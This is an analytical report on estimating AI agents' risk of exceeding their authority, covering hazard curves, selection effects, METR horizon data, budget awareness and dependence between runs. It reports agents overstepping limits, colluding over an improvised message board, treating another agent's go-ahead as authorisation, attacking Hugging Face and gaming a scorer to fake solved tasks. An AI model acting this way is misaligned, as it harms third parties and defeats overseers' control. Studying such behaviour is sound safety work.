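The pooled figure is correct when the operator knows nothing else about the run. A run that has made ten attempts without overstepping is probably one of the safer ones, and its chance of overstepping on the next attempt is about 3%. But the figure misleads an operator who knows that the task is risky. On such a task, the chance of overstepping on the eleventh attempt is still 20%. An operator who concludes from the pooled curve that agents become less likely to overstep as a run goes on may allow extra attempts on the tasks where they are most dangerous.

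Selection can also make a constant hazard appear to rise, because runs end when the agent finishes the task as well as when it oversteps. Suppose that at each attempt the agent has a 20% chance of finishing and a 0.5% chance of overstepping on easy tasks, and a 1% chance of finishing and a 2% chance of overstepping on hard tasks. With equal numbers of easy and hard tasks, the pooled hazard of overstepping rises from 1.25% at the first attempt to 1.8% at the eleventh, because most of the easy runs have finished by then.

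Pooling runs has already misled people about run length. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026), a study of coding agents, found that the relation between run length and success reversed depending on whether the agent or the task difficulty was held fixed. The paper advises against using length alone as a sign that a run is failing.

### Fitting a curve to task failures

Most of the argument over whether hazards change during a run concerns task failure rather than overstepping. METR, which evaluates AI models, measures an agent's time horizon, the length of task at which the agent succeeds half the time. Task length is measured by how long a person needs. METR estimates the horizon from a curve showing how success rates fall as tasks get longer, and several analysts have interpreted this curve as showing how an agent's risk of failure changes minute by minute. Zhao (2026) recounts the dispute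 in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, a November preprint, and argues that the curve can't settle it.

In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord observed that METR's data fitted well with a constant hazard rate, meaning that an agent that has not yet failed is equally likely to fail in each further minute of the time a human would need for the task. The agent would then have a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds 50% of the time. If its half-life is one hour, it should succeed at 25% of two-hour tasks and about 6% of four-hour tasks.

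Later analysts fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull, in which the chance of success on a task of length t is:

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^κ)

The constant s sets the time scale and κ sets the shape. The hazard is constant when κ = 1, falls over time when κ is below 1, and rises when κ is above 1. Fergus Hamilton reported in January 2026 that κ was between 0.6 and 0.9 for state-of-the-art models and about 0.37 for humans. With κ = 0.6, an agent that succeeds at 50% of one-hour tasks would succeed at 35% of two-hour tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks, well above the half-life prediction. Ord changed his mind the following month and concluded that agents' hazard rates decline as a task goes on.

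Constant hazards can produce nearly the same numbers. Suppose each task has its own constant failure rate λ per hour, and the rates vary between tasks according to an exponential distribution with a mean of one per hour. The agent's success rate at length t is the average of exp(−λt) over all tasks, which works out as:

S(t) = 1/(1 + t)

This gives 50% at one hour, 33% at two hours and 20% at four. An analyst who fitted a Weibull curve to these figures would report a falling hazard, even though the hazard doesn't fall in any individual task. Zhao simulated tasks whose hazards were constant but differed from task to task, and the fitted κ was 0.53, lower than the values Hamilton found for leading models.

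METR's curve has the form S(t) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β), where h is the time horizon and β sets how steeply success declines. Zhao assumes that tasks differ in difficulty but share a Weibull hazard with shape k, and proves that any k of at least β can produce this curve. If β is 0.8, the hazard within each task could be falling slightly (k = 0.8), constant (k = 1) or rising steeply (k = 2). The curve determines the direction only when β is above 1, in which case the hazard must be rising. A horizon curve of this form therefore can never rule out a rising hazard, however many tasks it is fitted to.

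### Running the same task twice

The curve doesn't show how much tasks differ, but repeated runs of the same task can. In the invented example with risky and safer tasks, 51% of runs get through ten attempts without overstepping. If all tasks were alike and the hazard really fell from 10.5% to 3%, two runs of the same task would both get through in 26% of cases, the square of 51%. With half the tasks risky and half safer, both runs get through in 41% of cases, because two runs of the same task tend to have the same result when the risk comes from the task.

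Zhao applies this idea to task success. The chance that two runs of the same task both succeed, known as pass-squared, gives a second curve to set beside the ordinary one. With a constant hazard, two runs of a one-hour task carry as much risk of failure as one run of an equally difficult two-hour task, so the agent should pass both one-hour runs as often as it passes a single two-hour run. If the hazard rises during a task, the second hour is more dangerous than the first, and the single task that matches two one-hour runs is shorter than two hours. If the hazard falls, the matching task is longer. In Zhao's model:

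chance that both runs succeed at length t = S(2^(1/k) × t)

The table applies this to a curve with β = 0.8 and a time horizon of one hour.

| Hazard within a task | k | One run of a one-hour task succeeds | Both of two runs succeed | Length of the matching single task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falling | 0.8 | 50% | 33% | 2 h 23 min |
| Constant | 1 | 50% | 36% | 2 h |
| Rising | 2 | 50% | 43% | 1 h 25 min |

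Zhao also proves a version that doesn't assume the Weibull shape. If the average hazard never increases with length, the matching task is at least twice as long. A matching task that is reliably less than twice as long is therefore evidence against a constant or falling average hazard.

### What METR's data show, and on what conditions

Zhao tested this on two public releases of METR's data, an older one with 170 tasks and a newer one with 228. No model in the main analyses had a 95% interval entirely within the range that indicates a falling hazard. Zhao says the tests failed to detect a decline but doesn't claim they ruled one out.

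There is some evidence that the chance of overstepping rises during a run for the strongest models. When Zhao compared only runs launched in separate batches, the intervals lay wholly on the rising side for all five models in the older release with time horizons of at least 100 minutes. Zhao could make this comparison for five of the ten strongest models in the newer release, and three of those five gave the same result. Across all the models that Zhao could analyse in the newer release, the median estimate of the matching task's length is about 1.6 times the original length.

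Merlet Echavarría's analysis of the same data supports the same conclusion. It found that the ordinary horizon is about 2.3 times as long as the task length at which four runs have a 50% chance of all succeeding. Zhao notes that this ratio depends on k, the number of runs, and in that model a constant hazard would make it four.

The evidence for a rise depends heavily on how METR obtained the human times. METR timed people doing some of the tasks and used estimates for the others. When Zhao kept only the timed tasks in the newer release, none of the ten strongest models had an interval entirely within the range that indicates a rise.

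It also depends on conditions that the data can't confirm. Repeated runs of the same task must be independent of one another. If runs launched together share a technical fault, they fail together, which looks like a rising hazard. Comparing runs from separate batches avoids this problem unless the fault persists across batches. In addition, the spread of difficulty must be the same for short and long tasks, METR's curve must have the right shape, and decisions to rerun a task must not have depended on earlier results.

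Even if all of that holds, the result describes change within a task only if a one-hour task behaves like the first hour of a longer one. METR's data never include the same task at two lengths. A k above 1 could just mean that tasks get harder for agents faster than they get longer for people. Zhao's paper is a new single-author preprint, and it discloses that AI assistants did much of the mathematics, which Zhao then checked. The negative result, that a declining success curve is no evidence that agents become more reliable as they go, is more secure because it rests on older theorems about mixtures.

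### From failing a task to exceeding authority

All of this is about failing a task. We can't infer from it whether the hazard of overstepping rises or falls during a run, because most failed runs break no limits, and an agent that completes its task by breaking a rule may count as a success. METR also measures task length in minutes of human work, which have no fixed relation to the number of attempts.

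The statistical lesson also applies to overstepping, and data on overstepping could answer the question more directly than METR's data can. A log can record the attempt at which an out-of-scope effect occurred, so repeated runs of a single task give a hazard for each attempt without comparing short tasks with long ones. Runs of the same task may still differ, for example because an early choice commits one run to a riskier approach. The hazard curve for one task can therefore partly reflect selection, though less than a curve pooled over hundreds of tasks.

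### Restarting an agent from the middle of a run

Experimenters can avoid selection altogether by fixing everything that has happened so far in a run and letting the agent continue from that point many times. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) did this at points along 47 failed coding runs, each 40 to 100 steps long, on tasks where the agent normally succeeded between 25% and 75% of the time. The median chance of success at the start of these runs was 50%, and the step that lowered that chance the most came a median of 28% of the way through. The runs reached a point of no return a median of six steps later, and none of them was lost only at the last step.

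The researchers selected runs that failed, so the chance of success had to drop at some point. The useful finding is how early it dropped, with most of these agents spending more than half of the run on a task they were no longer likely to complete.

That matters for overstepping even if its hazard stays constant. Past the point of no return, the chance of completing the task is close to zero, as it is on an impossible task. The example agent from the previous section has a 10% long-run chance of overstepping on an ordinary task and 20% on an impossible one. An agent that ruins its own task partway through a run moves from the first situation towards the second.

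*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) also found that faults start early. The researchers had a language model annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems, and the median fault began 18% of the way through. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on the contradiction.

One of the runs described, from a simulated software company, did include an out-of-scope effect. The agent needed information from a colleague. It renamed a user account, which the task didn't authorise, sent its question to the wrong person, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply.

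In this run, the early mistake caused the long wait, which made the mistake look earlier as a share of the run. So "18% of the way through" isn't evidence of a falling hazard. Measuring the hazard by attempt number avoids this problem, because it compares the faults at each attempt with the runs still going at that attempt.

There is little direct evidence on how rule-breaking changes with attempt number. Bouke cites a study of AI research agents by Huang and colleagues in which attempts at shortcuts rose over successive rounds of feedback. Such a rise would be expected if failure pushes agents towards forbidden routes, but it would need to be checked for selection effects, since runs that finish honestly may drop out first.

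### Losing sight of the limits

The clearest experimental evidence that the hazard of overstepping can jump comes from Ying and colleagues' simulated workplaces. An agent's working memory is finite, so in long runs the software around the model replaces older history with a summary. The summary may keep the goal and progress but omit the prohibitions. In one condition, Ying and colleagues deliberately removed the prohibitions from the summary but left the operator's rules unchanged. Separately, they varied whether the environment offered a tool for an unauthorised action. The agent could always finish the task in a permitted way.

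In the main experiment, five models each worked in six settings, for 1,200 runs in all. Each cell of the table gives the share of 300 runs that had loss of control.

| | No unsafe tool available | Unsafe tool available |
|---|---|---|
| Limits still in the agent's memory | 0% | 9.33% |
| Limits missing from the summary | 0% | 55% |

The zeros are largely due to the design, because an agent can't take an unauthorised action that the environment doesn't offer. The difference between 9.33% and 55% is the important result. Agents also sometimes overstepped when the limits were fully visible.

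The rate in ten further settings fell from 62% to 0% when Ying and colleagues restored the limits, as the previous section described. Each figure covers 250 runs, all with time pressure and an unsafe tool. Because the tasks, tools and models were the same in both sets of runs, differences in difficulty can't explain the fall.

A further comparison separates the effect of omitting the limits from the effect of summarising. In four of the ten settings, none of the 100 new runs with a summary that kept the limits lost control. The rate was 87% with summaries that omitted them. The 87% comes from the earlier runs behind the 62% result, restricted to the four settings with the highest rates (80% to 100%), so it probably overstates what a repeat would find. The new runs show that summarising did no harm in these settings as long as the summary kept the limits.

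These rates cover whole runs, so a jump in the hazard during a run is an inference. If an agent starts with its limits in memory and loses them when its history is compressed, it moves from the top row of the table to the bottom row partway through. The hazard also varied within each run by design, because the agent could not overstep with the unsafe tool until it had completed some ordinary steps and the tool appeared.

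A short test can miss a jump in the hazard, as an invented example shows. Suppose the hazard is 0.1% per attempt for the first 20 attempts, then 5% per attempt after the software summarises the history, and that only overstepping ends a run early. From runs of 20 attempts, a tester would estimate the risk at 2%. Assuming a constant hazard, the tester would then predict a risk of 3.9% over 40 attempts, when the true figure is 65%. More runs of 20 attempts would make the estimate more precise but would not reveal the jump.

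The 62% also combines very different rates. Rates ranged from 20% (granting access rights) to 100% (reversing a software release) across settings, and from 30% to 92% across models. If someone recovered the attempt numbers from these runs and pooled them, the selection effect alone could make the hazard appear to fall.

### Survival studies of agents

Survival analysis, which models the time until an event, has already been useful for studying a simpler kind of lapse. In *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026) adapted the marshmallow test, a psychology experiment in which children can have one treat now or two if they wait. At each of 20 steps, an agent either claimed a small reward, which ended the run, or waited for a larger one. The study covers 84,540 runs of eight models. Agents were allowed to claim early, so doing so shows impatience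 rather than overstepping.

Across all runs, 6.2% of agents claimed the reward at the start. The hazard was low afterwards, and 17.6% had claimed it by the end. These pooled figures combine eight models and 64 experimental conditions, some with very different risks. For example, telling the agent to act as a child rather than an adult multiplied the odds of claiming at a given step by 8.65. Selection would therefore produce an early spike, because high-risk agents tend to claim first and leave lower-risk agents in the remaining group. Other factors may also have contributed.

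A companion study, *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* (Manakina, Bogdanov and Lung, 2026), supports this interpretation. It used one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, in 19,200 runs. At the first decision, 12.5% of agents claimed the reward, and after that the hazard averaged under 1% per step. When the researchers removed both the ages and the instructions about how much the agent craved sweets, nearly all agents waited to the end, and few claimed the reward after the early steps. In the full data, most claims came from agents with particular roles.

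Selection can't explain all of the patterns that Bogdanov and colleagues found. GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku had nearly flat hazards, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had an early spike, but Llama 3.1 8B and Devstral Small each had two peaks, one of them late in the run. A mixture of constant hazards can only fall over time, because the riskier runs leave faster. The safer runs couldn't have dropped out first, because claiming the reward was the only way to end a run early. The late peak therefore means that the hazard rose during at least some runs of these two models.

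The models are small or old by the standards of late 2026. The study also doesn't show why the hazard rose. The agents knew how long they had to wait, and each step reminded them how much time had passed. Every run had the same length, so the sixteenth step was always the fifth from the end. The agents may have been responding to the time spent or to the time remaining, and these have very different consequences for longer runs.

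### Agents that know their budget

If an agent's behaviour depends on how many attempts it has left, a run with a budget of five attempts is not the same as the first five attempts of a run with a budget of 50. Similarly, a one-hour task may not resemble the first hour of a longer task.

Suppose an agent knows its budget, and its chance of overstepping is 0.5% on every attempt except the last, where it is 10%. Each run ends only when the agent oversteps or uses up its budget. These numbers are again invented. With a budget of five attempts, 11.8% of runs overstep. The table shows what different methods would predict for a budget of 50.

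| Method | Predicted risk over 50 attempts |
|---|---|
| Spread the 11.8% evenly over the five attempts and extend it | 71% |
| Take the hazard at attempt five as the new level from then on | Over 99% |
| Use the agent's actual rule | 30% |

Both extrapolations are far too high, even though the second analyst was more careful and looked at how the hazard rose from one attempt to the next. Extrapolations can also be too low. An agent that knows it has only five attempts might keep to the obvious methods, while one with 50 might have time to explore routes that lead outside its limits.

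Experiments suggest that agents differ in how much they respond to a budget. In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro was not told its remaining budget, and it averaged 13.77 searches when allowed 30 and 14.24 when allowed 100. For an agent like this, tests with a small budget may predict the risk under a larger one well. If each search had the same small chance of overstepping, the larger budget would raise the risk per run by only about 3%, because the agent would make few additional searches.

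Developers are also building agents that adjust to their remaining budget. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) includes a prompt that, after every step, gives the agent its remaining allowance of tokens, the units of text a model produces, and instructs it to plan again. The better agents adjust, the less we can infer from a test at one budget about their behavior at another.

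An operator can't assume that a more capable agent will track its budget better. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether five leading agents could estimate, during a task, how much more of their budget they would need. The correlation between an agent's capability and its awareness of its budget was only about 0.35.

Pressure from a shrinking budget might also affect overstepping directly. The nearest evidence is from Ying and colleagues, who added time pressure to some tasks. When the limits were missing and an unsafe tool was available, pressure raised the rate of loss of control from 49.3% to 60.7%. The effect varied by model, from a rise of 26.6 percentage points for GPT-5.6 Luna to a fall of 6.7 for MiniMax M2.7. This is only an analogy, because the pressure took forms such as an approaching release deadline and didn't increase as attempts ran out.

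Published evaluations rarely give enough information to tell whether the problem arises. Of the 102 that Bouke audited, 90 don't state whether the agent knew its budget. Five clearly disclosed the budget to the agent, and three clearly hid it.

Bouke has proposed, but not run, an experiment that would test an agent at several budgets, with each budget disclosed in some runs and hidden in others. The analyst would use the results at some budgets to predict the risk at the rest. If disclosure made no difference and the predictions held, an operator could use the hazards from short runs to estimate the risk of longer ones, within the range of budgets tested. If disclosure changed the hazards, the operator would need to test the agent at the budget planned for deployment, giving it the same information about that budget as in deployment.

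## Whether many runs of the same agent are independent

An operator who knows the risk in one run still has to work out the risk over many. As before, F(K) is the chance that a run has an out-of-scope effect within its budget of K attempts. If N runs are independent, the chance that at least one of them has such an effect is:

1 − (1 − F(K))^N

This is the elementary formula with whole runs as the trials. If F(K) is 1 in 1,000, it gives 63% over 1,000 runs and 99.995% over 10,000. Bouke restricts the formula to agents that share nothing, whose runs continue when another agent's run ends, and whose outcomes are independent. Cutting off communication doesn't guarantee independence, because the runs may still share a model, an environment or a difficult task.

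### From a small risk to near-certainty

The formula underlies a common argument that loss of control is only a matter of time. The argument has four premises:

1. Every run carries at least some fixed minimum risk, however small.
2. The runs are independent.
3. Nobody removes the risk after the first event.
4. The number of runs has no limit.

Assuming that the risk per run never falls below a fixed minimum is stronger than assuming it is always above zero. If developers keep improving their agents, the risk per run may shrink fast enough for the total risk to stay small. Suppose the risk is 1 in 10,000 for each of the first 1,000 runs and halves with every further 1,000. Over an endless series of runs, the expected number of events is only 0.2, and the chance of at least one is about 18%. A counterargument is that use grows too. If the number of runs doubles each time the risk halves, every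 period adds another 0.1 expected events, and the chance of at least one event approaches 100%, as it does with a fixed minimum.

Some settings may carry no risk. In Ying and colleagues' simulated workplaces, no agent lost control when the environment offered no unsafe tool. But an operator can rarely be sure that a real environment is free of risk, because a test without failures only puts an upper limit on the risk.

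The number of runs is also finite. At a risk of 1 in a billion per run, a million runs give a 0.1% chance of an event, and the developer may retire the model before that chance grows much. The chance reaches 50% after about 0.69/F(K) runs, or 693 runs at a risk of 1 in 1,000 and 693 million at 1 in a billion. Defenders of the argument can answer that successor models add more runs and may inherit the same weaknesses. The chance of overstepping within a single run levels off at e/h because the run ends, but each new run carries that risk again.

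The formula for the chance of at least one event doesn't need the premise about correction, because repairs made after the first event can't change the chance that it happens. The argument needs the premise only to get from one small event to an eventual irreversible one. If small events come first and each leads to a repair, the risk may fall long before anything severe happens.

Correction after an event depends on somebody noticing the event, understanding it and acting on it, and an irreversible event would leave no chance for correction. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI on 27 June to suspicious activity by agents in a cybersecurity evaluation. Responders found that the agents were using an improvised message board, but on-call staff decided that the evaluation did not need to stop. OpenAI reports that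 it took the affected system offline on 5 July, tightened access and resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July. Agents had built a new message board by the next day, and within a week they had broken into Hugging Face.

Independence is the assumption with the most evidence against it. If the runs are related, the risk can be lower or higher than the formula predicts, depending on why they are related.

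### Identical runs and unrelated runs

Suppose a model always gives the same output for the same input, and an operator runs it 1,000 times on one task in identical copies of one environment. Every run goes the same way, so the agent oversteps in all 1,000 runs or in none. If the operator picked the task at random and the agent oversteps on one task in 1,000, the chance of at least one overstep across all the runs is 0.1%, the same as for a single run.

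If the 1,000 runs are instead on unrelated tasks in separate environments, whether the agent oversteps while booking a flight is no evidence of whether it will overstep while repairing a spreadsheet. The formula then applies, and the chance of at least one event is 63%. The expected number of events is one in both cases, but with identical runs that average comes from a 0.1% chance of 1,000 events.

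Real deployments fall between these extremes. Language models usually generate text with some randomness, so repeated runs of the same task differ. If the task fixes the risk of an overstep at 1% and only the random choices vary, the runs are independent for anyone who knows that risk. An operator who doesn't know it can't treat them as independent, because an overstep in one run is evidence that the task is risky and that the next run may overstep too.

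Unrelated tasks can be linked in the same way through the model. If training has left the model with an undetected bad habit, an event on one task is some evidence about the risk on all the others.

### The beta-binomial model

When runs share a source of risk, the chance of at least one event can be lower than if the runs were independent, even if the average risk per run is the same. Suppose an operator picks one task at random and runs it 1,000 times. One task in ten carries a 1% risk per run and the others carry none, so the average risk is 1 in 1,000 per run. The chance of at least one event is about 10%, compared with 63% if the runs were independent. About nine in ten such batches would have no events, and the rest would have about ten each.

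The beta-binomial model replaces these two kinds of task with a continuous range of risks. Each situation, meaning a task with its environment and settings, has a hidden risk θ. The model draws θ from a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. Every run in that situation then has an independent chance θ of an event. The average risk is α/(α + β), and the correlation between two runs in the same situation is:

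ρ = 1/(α + β + 1)

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, apply this model to a system that answers the same question many times. Their event is a correct answer, but the mathematics works for any yes-or-no outcome. The chance that n runs in one situation contain no event is:

P(no event) = B(α, β + n) / B(α, β)

Here B is the beta function, which most statistical software includes. For large n, this chance falls roughly in proportion to n^(−α), much more slowly than the exponential fall under independence.

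With α = 0.1 and β = 99.9, the average risk is again 1 in 1,000, but the risk is below about six in a million in half of all situations. A small number of dangerous situations account for most of the average.

| Runs in one situation | Expected events | Chance of any event if independent | Chance of any event with shared risk | Average number of events when there are any, with shared risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
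| 100 | 0.1 | 9.5% | 6.7% | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 63% | 21% | 4.7 |
| 10,000 | 10 | Over 99.9% | 37% | 27 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 60% | About 1,700 |

The expected number of events in a batch of 1,000 runs is one whether the runs are independent or share risk, but shared risk makes the events cluster. With shared risk, nearly four in five batches have no events, and the rest average 4.7. With independent runs, batches that have any events average 1.6.

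With shared risk, the chance still approaches 100% as the number of runs grows, because a beta distribution gives every situation some risk. If some situations had no risk, the chance would level off at the share of situations that had risk.

The correlation behind this difference, ρ, is only about 0.01 in the example, and an analyst comparing pairs of runs could easily miss it. It matters because events are rare. After one event, the chance of an event in another run of the same situation rises from 0.1% to 1.1%.

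Bay and Yearick also convert ρ into an effective number of runs:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

For 1,000 runs in one situation, n_eff is about 92, and it can't exceed 1/ρ, or 101, however many runs there are. n_eff describes how precisely the runs estimate the average rate, so it can't be used to calculate the chance of at least one event. Putting 92 runs into the elementary formula for that chance gives 8.8%, but the true answer is 21%.

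Differences in risk between situations make runs dependent only if the runs share situations. The next table shows this for the same beta distribution and the same 1,000 runs.

| How the 1,000 runs are divided | Chance of at least one event |
|---|---|
| 1,000 situations, one run each | 63% |
| 100 situations, ten runs each | 62% |
| Ten situations, 100 runs each | 50% |
| One situation, 1,000 runs | 21% |

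The independence formula may therefore be fairly accurate for a developer whose customers use an agent for thousands of different purposes, even if some purposes are far riskier than others. It is much less accurate for an evaluator who runs one benchmark task thousands of times. The table assumes that the risks of different situations are unrelated, so a flaw in the model that affected every situation would lower the upper figures too.

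### Limits that hold for any dependence

Without a model of how runs are related, an operator can still put limits on the risk. Bouke gives them as:

F(K) ≤ chance of at least one event ≤ min(1, N × F(K))

The lower limit holds because the chance that at least one run oversteps can't be smaller than the chance that a particular run does. The two chances are equal if all the runs behave identically. The upper limit is the sum of the chances for all the runs, and it is exact if no two runs ever both overstep. That could happen if there were only one file to delete, since once one agent deleted it, the others couldn't.

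If each run has a 1 in 1,000 chance of loss of control, the chance of at least one such event in 100 runs is between 0.1% and 10%, and the independence formula gives 9.5%. For 1,000 runs the limits are 0.1% and 100%, a range too wide to be of almost any use to the operator. Bay and Yearick prove that if the runs share a hidden risk, as in the beta-binomial model, the chance cannot exceed the independence value. Under that assumption, the upper limit for 1,000 runs falls to 63%.

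Measuring the average risk and the correlation between pairs of runs does not narrow the range much further. The example with two kinds of task and the beta-binomial example have the same average risk and almost the same correlation, 0.009 and 0.010. The first gives a 10% chance of an event over both 1,000 and a million runs, while the second gives 21% over 1,000 and 60% over a million. An analyst could fit either model to the same pairs of runs and would get very different forecasts depending on which one they chose.

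*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) proves a related result for groups of agents that work together. If an analyst estimates the group's reliability using a wrong dependence model, more data shrinks the margin of error but doesn't correct the estimate.

Their alternative is to measure how often agents comply or fail together and then calculate the worst case that fits the measurements. On data from a four-stage pipeline, measuring fourteen quantities instead of ten raised the guaranteed minimum chance that the whole pipeline would follow its rules from 25% to 41%. The calculation must consider every combination of outcomes, and the number of combinations doubles with each added agent, so the method suits a small pipeline much better than thousands of runs.

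### How often copies of a model fail together

Bhardwaj and colleagues also measured dependence directly by giving 18,000 missions to pairs of agents in which one agent handed its work to the other. When both agents were instances of the same small model, both failed on 90.0% of the missions on which at least one failed, and the correlation between their failures was 0.916. If the two agents failed about equally often, these figures imply that both failed on a little over a third of missions, compared with about one in seven if their failures had been independent.

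On the same assumption, at least one agent failed on about 40% of missions, compared with about 60% if their failures had been independent. But the dependence also made both agents more likely to fail on the same mission. This matters to an operator who uses one copy of a model to check another, because the checker will tend to miss the cases in which the first copy fails.

The 90.0% doesn't measure shared weaknesses alone, because the agents worked on the same mission and a bad handover could have caused the second agent to fail. Bhardwaj and colleagues got better evidence by replacing one agent with a different model. The association between failures fell significantly in all six comparisons, across three ways of connecting agents. Choosing the replacement from a different company, rather than the same one, made no significant further difference.

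A similar pattern appears in METR's repeated runs of the same task. Zhao cites an analysis by Nguyen and Fithian, who found that the agent either succeeded every time or failed every time in 83% of METR's sets of repeated runs. If the runs were independent, this would have happened in about 60% of sets. Part of the excess may come from tasks being harder or easier than their length suggests, and part from the shared technical faults described earlier or from a model that produces nearly the same output each time.

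Bay and Yearick's measurements suggest that dependence between attempts comes mainly from differences between tasks. After accounting for some problems being harder than others, they found that the remaining dependence between attempts at the same problem was close to zero. This is consistent with runs being independent once the task's risk is known. However, their systems only answered questions and had no environment in which one attempt could affect another.

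None of these studies measured loss of control. Nguyen and Fithian analysed task failures, and Bay and Yearick analysed correct answers. Bhardwaj and colleagues counted breaches of a contract, a set of rules for an agent that can include limits on tool use and spending. Such breaches are closer to overstepping, but an agent can commit one without exceeding its authority. Given these studies, independence is a poor default for runs of the same task, but there is no value of ρ in them for out-of-scope effects.

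### When runs affect one another

The formulas above treat each run's risk as fixed, but that risk can rise if one agent can influence another. Suppose 1,000 agents each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of overstepping on their own, but the first to do so tells the others, and each of them then has a 50% chance of joining in. The chance of at least one event is still 63%, but the expected number of events rises from one to more than 300. An evaluator who tested the agents separately would correctly predict the chance of at least one event but greatly underestimate the expected number.

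The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is the best-documented case of this kind. OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks, and launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, examined records at OpenAI's offices.

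On 8 July an agent with an impossible task left a request for help where other agents could find it. More than 50 agents joined the resulting message board within a few hours. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face. METR concludes that they mainly wanted to learn how the evaluation scored their answers, so that they could make impossible tasks appear solved.

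Participation was heavily clustered. METR identified 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, and over 90% of them (at least 480) quickly joined the attack. If OpenAI launched 20,000 agents, 700 participants would be 3.5% of the total. If each agent had decided independently at that rate, about 19 of the 533 would have joined.

Communication can't explain the whole difference. Agents usually looked for the board because they were stuck, so the 533 were probably more inclined to break rules than the average agent. About 95% of the agents in the attack were instances of one internal research model. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that severe forms of unauthorised communication had become more common during a training run that contributed to this model. The runs therefore shared a disposition before they communicated.

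The runs also shared their working conditions, so one decision about settings raised the risk in all of them at once. OpenAI had left out the safeguards it applies to its public products. In a test OpenAI built afterwards, the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with the software and instructions of the public ChatGPT.

There is still direct evidence that messages changed what agents did. OpenAI describes an agent that had reasoned it should not do unauthorised harm to a real system. Another agent then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation and continued. Other agents read the board and declined to take part, and some objected to particular tactics. How willing an agent was to overstep depended partly on what other runs had written, which the independence assumption rules out.

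Hundreds of runs took part in the incident, and each one that had an out-of-scope effect counts toward the failure rate per run. But the incident provides only one observation for predicting whether the next large evaluation will go the same way. Treating the 700 participating runs as 700 independent failures would make any estimate look far more precise than it is.

METR's counts are also approximate. The investigators relied heavily on AI agents to read more than a thousand very long transcripts, and they warn that these agents made errors. Some of the 533 may have joined only briefly. OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered, and OpenAI and METR agreed on the list of questions.

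Similar channels have appeared elsewhere. Seven of the 22 incidents in Bouke's audit involved several agents, and in all seven the agents improvised a shared channel that the environment was not supposed to provide.

### The ratio between never-solved and solved tasks

Bouke calculates that a never-solved task was about 47 times as likely as a solved one to come up on the message board. The figure follows from OpenAI's count of 198 never-solved tasks out of 898 and the 93% of discussed tasks that were among those 198.

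Bouke divides the share of never-solved tasks that came up on the board by the share of solved tasks that did. If D is the number of different tasks discussed, the ratio is:

(0.93 × D / 198) ÷ (0.07 × D / 700) ≈ 47

D cancels out, so the ratio doesn't depend on how many tasks agents discussed. For example, if they discussed all 198 never-solved tasks (100%), they also discussed about 15 of the 700 solved ones (2.1%). Because OpenAI rounded the 93%, the true ratio could be from about 44 to 51.

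The calculation assumes that both of OpenAI's percentages refer to the same 898 tasks. Attributing the result to impossibility also assumes that "never solved" is a good stand-in for "impossible", and there is some reason to doubt that. METR cites an estimate by ExploitGym's creators that 30% to 40% of the tasks are impossible to solve in the intended way, but only 22% had never been solved. Either the estimate is too high, or models had found the expected answer to some impossible tasks by other means, in which case the "solved" group includes those tasks.

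A task counts as discussed if even one agent mentioned it, whether or not that agent joined the attack. The ratio therefore doesn't measure the factor by which an impossible task raises an agent's chance of overstepping.

Dependence between runs may also have increased the difference in which tasks agents discussed. Agents with impossible tasks shared the aim of deceiving the scorer, and some with the same task formed teams. These agents had a reason to write to one another, while an agent that could solve its task had little reason to write at all. A small difference in how often agents first looked for help could therefore have grown into a large difference in which tasks they discussed. Because of this dependence, a margin of error that treated the tasks as independent would be too narrow.

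OpenAI's data also support the earlier point that longer runs may explain part of the ratio. OpenAI ran its agents at seven levels of reasoning effort, which limit how much text a model may produce during a task. According to Bouke's reading of OpenAI's chart, almost no agents used the board at the three lowest levels, and about 7% did at the highest.

### Whether sharing amounts to a larger budget

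One way to model agents that share their findings is to treat N agents with K attempts each as a single agent with N × K attempts. Bouke regards this as a hypothesis to test and warns that a pooled budget is not generally the same as many separate runs.

The example agent from earlier sections has a 1% chance of overstepping at each attempt and a 9% chance of completing its task or stopping. Ten separate runs of up to ten attempts each have a 49% chance of at least one out-of-scope effect. A single run of up to 100 attempts has a 10% chance, because the agent usually finishes or stops long before reaching the limit. Treating the ten runs as one larger run assumes that all ten agents stop as soon as one does. That assumption did not hold on OpenAI's message board, where agents continued after others had finished.

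The two calculations give the same result when the task is impossible and the agents never give up, because only an overstep can then end a run. With a 1% chance of overstepping at each attempt, ten runs of ten attempts and one run of 100 both give a 63% chance of at least one overstep. The July incident was probably close to this case, since OpenAI says that its agents rarely gave up, and most of the tasks they discussed had never been solved. In this case, sharing information between runs can raise the overall chance only by raising the chance at each attempt. If passing on what works doubled the chance at each attempt to 2%, the 63% would become 87%.

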